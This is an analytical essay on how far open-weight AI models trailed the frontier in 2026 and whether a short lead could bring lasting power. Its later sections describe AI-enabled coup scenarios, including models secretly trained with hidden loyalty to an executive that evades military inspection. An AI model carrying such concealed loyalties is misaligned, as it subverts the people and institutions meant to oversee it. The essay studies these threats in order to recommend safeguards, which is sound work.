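Companies rarely say when their staff began using a model. OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI published results for o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Both intervals only approximate the hidden lead. OpenAI tested and refined GPT-4 before releasing it, so the August version was less useful than the released one, and the o3 that customers received may also have differed from the version announced in December.

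The effect on the gap can still be large. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was three points behind the best model then on sale. OpenAI had already announced o3 in December, and the version it later released scored about seven points above R1. If the December version was as good, the true gap was more than twice the published one.

A restricted release has a similar effect. CAISI's July 2026 assessment included Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview. It scored 57% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on another cyber test, so the hidden advantage was limited to some skills.

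Followers hold models back too. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks. If a leader finishes its models four months before release and a follower finishes its models one month before, the true lag is three months longer than the measured lag.

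Three months is probably near the upper end of how long a leader now waits before releasing a model. The best model usually keeps first place for only about seven weeks, so a leader that waits four months risks releasing a model that is already behind. If a leader stopped selling its best models, perhaps so that only it could use them for research, the published lag could become almost meaningless.

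### How eight points can mean four months or seven

The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points equal 6.4 to 6.9 months of progress, but Epoch AI's headline lag is four months.

The 8-point gap and the four-month lag can both be right because they are measured differently. The gap compares the best estimate of each model's score, while the lag relies on Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up. Under that rule, a follower that is two points behind might still score higher than the leader in 8% of Epoch AI's recalculations, which is enough to count as level.

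Without this tolerance, the lag is six months instead of four. The frontier gains about 2.3 points in those two extra months, so a follower can in effect count as caught up while still about that far behind. Six months is the better estimate, because the tolerance always resolves uncertainty in the follower's favour.

The remaining difference is partly due to the time between model releases. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to measure the follower's lag: from the leader just above, from the leader just below, or from a smooth line through all the leaders. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. It lagged Gemini 3 Pro by 5.0 months, GPT-5 by 8.4 months and a straight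 line between them by 6.8 months.

Most published lags are also measured on the day a follower's model is released, when the gap is smallest. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September. Between December 2025 and July 2026, a new best open-weight model appeared about every two months, so lags measured on release days were about a month shorter than the average over the period.

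A lag of a given length now also means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI found that models that don't reason step by step before answering have gained about 6 points a year on the ECI. At that pace, a six-month lag is a gap of about 3 points. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that pace the same lag is a gap of 7 points. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, and at least four. He wrote that this was fewer months than before, but that each month now represents more progress.

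### Equal scores and unequal work

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a model completes. It does not measure how many tasks the model's owner could afford to run or how often the model would finish a much longer job.

AISI and CAISI measured the second of these with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and two of them finished in six and seven of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability and efficiency over long tasks, and less to knowledge of cybersecurity.

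Suppose a leader and a follower each have a model that completes 60% of the short tasks on a benchmark. The follower has a tenth as many chips to run its model on, and its model needs twice as much computing for each job. On long jobs, the two models succeed about as often as the best American models and Kimi K3 did in the network attack:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the benchmark | 60% | 60% |
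| Long jobs attempted each day | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Success rate on long jobs | 65% | 10% |
| Long jobs completed each day | 65,000 | 500 |

The measured lag is zero, but the leader completes 130 times as much long work. Computing power accounts for a factor of 20 and reliability for the rest. However, ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well. A model that finishes one of its ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

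Repeated attempts can make up for some unreliability. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time. Retrying helps when failure is harmless and the user can recognise success. It helps less in a real cyberattack, where a failed attempt might alert the victim. The simulated network had no penalty for alerting the victim.

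Retries are often affordable because followers' models tend to be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, on a broader set of tests, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 a task and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. At those prices, a fixed budget would buy more than three times as many attempts with GLM-5.3 as with Claude Opus 5.

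Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of copies that can run no longer depends on the developer's own chips. An American cloud company can run Kimi K3 on as many machines as it likes. The example in the table therefore applies best to a country that has few chips and cannot rent more abroad, or to a developer that keeps its weights private.

### Errors that make followers look worse

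An average over many fields can hide a follower's strengths. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three sets of mathematics problems and slightly higher on one of the two science tests, although its overall score was much lower. GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. Its successor is probably narrower than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. A narrow model can be enough for a user whose work falls within its strengths.

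Some of the tests on which followers do best are also too easy to reveal an advantage. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three mathematics sets, and so did almost every other model in CAISI's comparison. These tests could hardly have shown a large advantage in mathematics, whether it belonged to GLM-5.2 or to the leaders.

Leaders also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. CAISI's results are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified but less than one point higher on the private PortBench, a difference within the margin of error. If leaders and followers gain equally from tuning, the lag measured on public benchmarks is about right, but the private tests suggest that followers have gained more.

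Evaluators may also fail to get the best performance out of a follower's model. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it did not adjust its tests to suit them. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Zhipu and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who did not know about the prompt could have mistaken the lower score for evidence of a lag.

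CAISI tested the American models, by contrast, with some safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse these cyber tasks, an advantage ordinary customers do not get. Wherever the safeguards held, a criminal choosing between the public version of a closed model and an open-weight model would face a smaller gap than CAISI measured, or none.

Benchmark scores may also have missed an improvement among followers. On both public and private tests, followers came closest to the leaders around the time of R1's release. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but followers could have become more useful even while their measured lag grew.

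### A corrected range

The most recent estimates still disagree. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, which compares all models on one fixed version of an index. The tracker put most open-weight models two to six months behind on release, and the newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 64 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that, after a change in the tests, the same model scored 47 on the current Artificial Analysis index in late November, against the leader's 65. The article suggests the lag could grow to nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation.

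A reasonable estimate of the average lag between the best open-weight models and the published frontier in general capability in 2026 is five to nine months. The starting point is Epoch AI's stricter figure of six months. CAISI's results of six and eight months are a reason to raise the estimate, because they describe release days and so are about a month too short. The lags of 8 to 10 months on private tests are another. Poor hosting, the larger number of closed models tested and AISI's shorter lags in cyber are reasons to lower it. The range has perhaps a 70% chance of containing the true average, because evaluators with different tests and methods mostly get results within it.

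The lag is more likely to be 6 to 12 months when followers are compared with the best models that leaders have in private. Confidence in that range is low because only a few dated cases show how long leaders hold models back, and followers' own delays are even less well documented. Neither range accounts for how many copies each side can run, and the leader's advantage there may be many times larger than a lag in months would suggest.

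## How long a lead must last to give lasting power

In 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the published frontier by roughly five to nine months. Whether a lead that long gives its holder lasting power depends on the conversion time, the time the leader needs to turn better AI into power it keeps after rivals catch up.

A leader that wants to use a capability while no one else has it must act before a follower matches it, but one that wants to grow richer than its rivals can benefit from every year it stays ahead, even if its lead is never more than a few months.

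| Route to lasting power | Time the leader needs | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A single decisive act, such as seizing a state or disabling a rival | Days to months for the act, but possibly years of preparation | Nuclear retaliation and early responses by rivals |
| Outgrowing other economies | About ten years to a 100-fold income gap in Sytsma's faster simulations | Slow adoption and the spread of technology |
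| Entrenchment through contracts, infrastructure, standards or law | Months to sign contracts, years to build data centres or change laws | Regulation and customers who switch |

### A single decisive act

A decisive strategic advantage, as Nick Bostrom uses the term, only has to last long enough for the leader to use it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that the speed of AI progress largely determines whether one project gains such an advantage. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project will probably complete the transition before any other project begins it. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

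When progress is rapid, a lead of a few months can become a large gap in capability. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a leader that is four months ahead when AI systems take over AI research. If software then made three years' worth of progress in four months, which Davidson and Houlden considered about 40% likely, the leader's models would be as far ahead of its rival's as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page.

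"AI-Enabled Coups" examines how a small group, such as a company's executives or a head of state and a few officials, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Its scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The systems available when it was written were far less capable than that.

Some coups have succeeded with very few people. Davidson and colleagues report that 150 soldiers overthrew a president of Gabon, 60 deposed one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. These groups won because the rest of the army did not stop them. An army is less likely to let a coup succeed in an established democracy, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Plotters with AI would have to disable the forces that might resist, or build a stronger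 force of their own.

The lead they would need depends on their method:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could order military AI systems that obey one person. This requires no lead over other developers, but the armed forces would first have to replace many soldiers with autonomous weapons, which could take years.
- **Hidden loyalty.** A company's chief executive could secretly train its models to serve him and to build the same loyalty into the military systems they design. The company would need a lead while the armed forces were developing and inspecting those systems, so that no outsider could detect the loyalty.
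- **Exclusive capabilities.** A group with far better hacking tools could take control of military robots, or it could design and build weapons in secret. Its lead would have to last until it was ready to act, because others with similar models could strengthen their defences.

Hidden loyalty is the clearest example of how a short lead could produce lasting power. Once the armed forces had deployed AI systems secretly loyal to a company executive, the executive could use them even if rival companies had since built better models. But those rivals might also be able to detect the loyalty that earlier inspectors had missed.

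Power seized in a coup could outlast the AI lead that made the coup possible. The new ruler could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems and would then need few human supporters to stay in power.

Opponents can stop a decisive act before they catch up in AI. Suppose a leader needs four months to prepare an attack, and its rival needs six months to build a comparable model. If the rival discovers the plan after one month and can sabotage the leader's data centres within two more, it can stop the attack a month before the leader is ready. The leader's conversion time must therefore be shorter than both the lag and the time its rival takes to discover the plan and respond.

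Gan makes a similar comparison for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, the leader has to discover the breach and restart its programme before the follower catches up. In his scenario, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, because both countries keep adding chips. An agreement that at first gives the leader enough time to respond could later give it too little.

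In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but only temporarily. Even if the leader waits until the pause ends, it reaches the top of the capability index first, in month 39.6. The follower's lead would bring lasting power only if the follower could use it before then, which is a reason to doubt Gan's assumption that overtaking the leader would be decisive.

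Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a brief lead could let one country dominate all the others. The leader would have to prevent almost all retaliation, probably at the first attempt. If a rival had 100 usable warheads and the leader had an independent 99% chance of disabling each one, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one survived. To reduce that to about 10%, the leader would need a 99.9% chance of disabling each warhead. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable all the warheads together, but the leader could not fully test it in advance.

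History also suggests that having a powerful weapon first is not enough to secure lasting power. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but its monopoly did not give it control over the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and conquering another great power with them would have meant enormous losses even without the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Deterrence gives much less protection against a coup, because a government can hardly threaten its own capital with nuclear weapons. If the coup succeeded, the plotters might also gain control of the country's arsenal. A short lead in AI is therefore more likely to bring lasting control of one state than of the world, although Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup in the leading country could be a step towards world domination.

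### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

Under ordinary growth, a larger economy does not pull away from a smaller one. If both grow 3% a year, the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all work, including physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output, so a larger economy would grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation

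Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where *Y₀* is output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* is how strongly the size of the economy raises its growth rate. The table applies the equation to a leader that begins with 60% of world output and a growth rate of 10% a year. The rest of the world acts as a single economy, and no technology spreads between the two.

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Ratio | Time until the leader's output next doubles |
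|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 5 years |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 6 months |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 | 18 days |

The leader takes nine years to reach six times the rest of the world's output, but less than one more year to reach 51 times. The final stage cannot be realistic, because the equation gives infinite output in year 10.

In this example, the rest of the world follows the leader's path exactly five years later. A six-month lag would give the leader a much smaller advantage. If both economies grew 30% a year, the leader's output would be only 14% higher than with no lead. For a six-month lead to open a 100-fold gap between economies that started at the same size, both would have to double about every four weeks. Davidson thinks that doubling within weeks may eventually be possible, but notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate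 growth significantly.

In Sytsma's simulations, the gap can become very large without such rapid growth, because the time lag between the leader and the follower grows. But among the runs with self-reinforcing AI research, those that reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years took about ten years on average to reach it.

At that point, a leader that invested 10% of its income in hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income each year. The follower could not compete by spending more, even with equally good models. But the leader still might not be able to coerce a much poorer country with nuclear weapons.

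Smaller gaps can also bring power, but they still take years to open. If two incomes start equal and the leader's grows 10% a year relative to the follower's, it will be twice the follower's after about seven years and five times after about 17. At 26% a year, these periods fall to about three and seven years.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest, because other countries that trade freely with one another can grow faster than the leader if their combined economy is larger. Davidson therefore concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output, while the United States has about a quarter. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and suggests that a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but it would reach 73% if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone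 else's. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could outgrow other countries without such a rise.

Even a country with more than half would probably have to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to his argument. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. For example, an American AI system might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots. Those robots could build more robots, and much of the new industry would be in Germany.

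An online commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects less diffusion once AI systems do all the important research, because rivals will find no human employees who know its secrets to recruit or use as spies. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. This argument applies better to research secrets than to products, because a country that exports robots cannot stop its customers from taking them apart.

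Slow adoption is a problem for the leader even if it keeps its secrets. Companies can get access to a new model in an afternoon, but they still have to redesign their work, build machines and obtain permits. If this takes ten years, a six-month lead in models gives the leader's companies only a small head start. Rapid growth therefore depends on AI systems that can also do most of the work of adopting AI.

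### Entrenchment after the lead has gone

A leader can use a temporary advantage to secure a position that does not depend on having the best model and so can last after a rival catches up. It can sign long contracts, reserve scarce chips and electricity, or persuade customers to build their software around its products. A government can write technical standards that favour its companies.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, lists three reasons others give for expecting AI leads to last. Competitors may struggle to raise enough money for data centres, export controls may keep advanced chips from them, and customers may find it expensive to replace a model that is part of a larger product. Microsoft's Office 365, for example, has over 400 million paid users, who may find it easier to use the AI model already in their software than to look for a better one.

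How much a leader can gain from a short lead depends on how many customers are choosing a supplier during that time. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI under three-year contracts, and the leader has the best model for six months. If the market is not growing, about a sixth of the contracts expire during that period. The leader can win at most about $17 billion a year of business, but it keeps what it wins for three years.

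If total spending instead doubles every year, it reaches $141 billion after six months. The leader could win the $17 billion of expiring contracts and $41 billion of new business, which together make up 41% of the market. But if the contracts it won stayed the same size, they would make up only 10% of the market two years later. Rapid growth makes it easier to win a large share during a short lead and harder to keep it afterwards. This fits OpenAI's experience, as Anthropic overtook it in revenue mainly by winning new business.

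Customers may also stay because, like many Google Search users, they don't consider the alternatives. Businesses that buy AI systems probably compare suppliers more carefully, since a better or cheaper model can save them millions. Many also use several models, which makes it easier to move work between them.

Regulators can end an entrenched position, but they often act slowly. Google had long dominated the search market when the European Union ordered it to share search data. Davidson and colleagues note that complex competition cases can last for years, and that American law allows monopolies that do not behave anti-competitively. A company can also use its influence to delay new laws, because blocking a political decision is often much easier than getting one made.

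A leading company might also use the law to protect itself, for example by lobbying for safety or security rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow. Such rules could last much longer than its technical lead, but the company would depend on the government not to change them. Legal protection therefore gives a company less independent power than control over an army would.

A country can keep influence over AI after it loses its lead in models. America's power to restrict chip exports comes from its position in the chip supply chain, not from having the best AI models. If another country built an equally good model, America could still limit how many chips that country had to run it.

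### Does use matter more than leadership?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends on how widely a country uses a new technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which many industries can use. These technologies raise a country's productivity only after companies throughout the economy have adopted them, which usually takes decades. A country therefore needs many engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses, as well as a few leading inventors.

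In one of Ding's historical cases, Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanised production more widely and became the leading economic power. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some computer components but did not overtake the United States, which adopted computers in more industries.

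Wider use can outweigh a better model. Suppose the leader's AI raises productivity by 60% at companies that use it, and the follower's by 50%. If companies that produce 20% of the leader's output adopt AI, the leader's total productivity rises by 12%. If companies that produce 40% of the follower's output adopt it, the follower's total productivity rises by 20%.

Ding's argument is strongest against the idea that a lead of a few months will bring economic dominance. It is weaker against the idea that such a lead could allow a decisive act, such as disabling an army, because that does not require AI in every factory. AI could also spread faster than electricity or computers did if it can redesign companies' work itself. People had to do that redesign for the technologies Ding studied, so those cases cannot show how quickly companies will adopt AI that can do it for them.

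Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes what he calls the "durable lead assumption" behind the claim that governments should relax AI regulation to win a race with their rivals. He argues that this policy makes sense only if a temporary burst of speed creates a lasting lead, regulation substantially slows developers, and getting ahead improves security more than weaker oversight harms it. He rejects all three assumptions.

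For evidence that leads do not last, Abiri uses comparisons of the best American and Chinese models:

| Measure | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

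Abiri notes that the American lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had reduced innovation at the affected companies.

The figures exaggerate how completely China caught up. MMLU and MATH have a maximum score, so the gap between models shrinks as they all approach it. Later measurements on harder tests still found Chinese models months behind. But a lag of months supports Abiri's argument, which is only that such leads are too short to justify permanently weaker safeguards.

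Abiri accepts that a temporary lead, such as a year of superiority, could be valuable if a country used it to protect critical infrastructure, establish dominant standards or make breakthroughs in defence. His objection therefore depends on how long those changes take as well as how long the lead lasts. A one-year lead would be too short for changes that took five years, but a six-month lead might be enough if the country could repair its most important software in three months.

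Military technology offers some evidence against the view that leads disappear quickly. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become too complex to copy easily, even for a country that steals the designs. An imitator also needs specialised factories, experienced engineers and knowledge that the original developer gained through years of testing.

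Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, and Germany's first equivalent followed less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. China had far more information about its rival's technology than Germany did, but still had great difficulty with parts such as the engines. The 12-year gap is only a rough guide to how hard the F-22 was to imitate, because China began work on the J-20 before the F-22 entered service.

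An AI model is much easier to copy than a fighter jet, because a thief who obtains the model's weights has the finished product, while someone who steals a jet's blueprints still has to build it. But a military AI system also needs sensors, secure communications, weapons and trained staff. A rival could match the leader's model within months but still take years to build a comparable force around it.

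This complexity also slows the leader down. If the armed forces need eight years to build weapons that use a new model, the leader cannot gain that military advantage during a six-month lead. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore supports the idea that military leads can last once a country has built them, but does not show that a country can turn a short lead in AI models into a military one.

### Who would hold the power

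A lead can be too short to give a company lasting power but long enough to give it to the country where the company operates. A new model usually takes first place after about seven weeks, but the leading models have all come from three American companies.

This rotation limits both outgrowth and entrenchment for a single company. Its customers can move to a rival that is nearly as good, and a government can hire that rival to inspect the company's models. This protection would weaken if AI progress accelerated sharply. If three years of progress took only four months, a seven-week lead would equal more than a year of progress at the old pace. The leading company might also have stronger models it had not released.

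The leading companies could hold more power together than any of them holds alone. If only three companies have models that can do a certain job, a customer who needs a model for that job has to use one of the three. The companies could agree to raise prices or refuse access, although competition law generally forbids this. They might also make similar choices without an agreement, for example because they all face the same security rules. A fourth company with a comparable model would weaken the group, even if it never took the lead.

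The country's power depends on whether its government can direct these companies. If it can only tax them, it gains revenue when they succeed. If it can decide which foreigners may buy their models, it gains influence abroad. If it can take exclusive control of the best models, it could use them for military purposes. In each case, it matters little which company leads, as long as all the leading companies are in the same country.

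Competition between companies can protect people at home, but it can also make the country's lead harder to keep, because rival companies want to sell their models abroad and those sales spread the technology. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need strong internal coordination to outgrow the rest of the world. He suggests that a small group that had seized power might be coordinated enough, because it could use obedient AI systems to block trade that helped other countries catch up.

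A democratic government could achieve some of the same coordination by merging the leading AI projects. Davidson and colleagues think this might give the merged project a lead of many years, but they warn that it would also increase the risk of a coup. There might be nobody outside the project with the expertise to inspect its models, and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier. They recommend that governments avoid a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

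Competition among AI companies does not remove the danger either. A head of state could buy AI systems from all of them and order them all to obey one person. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what government AI systems may do, as well as buying from more than one supplier. In particular, they want rules that stop any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup.
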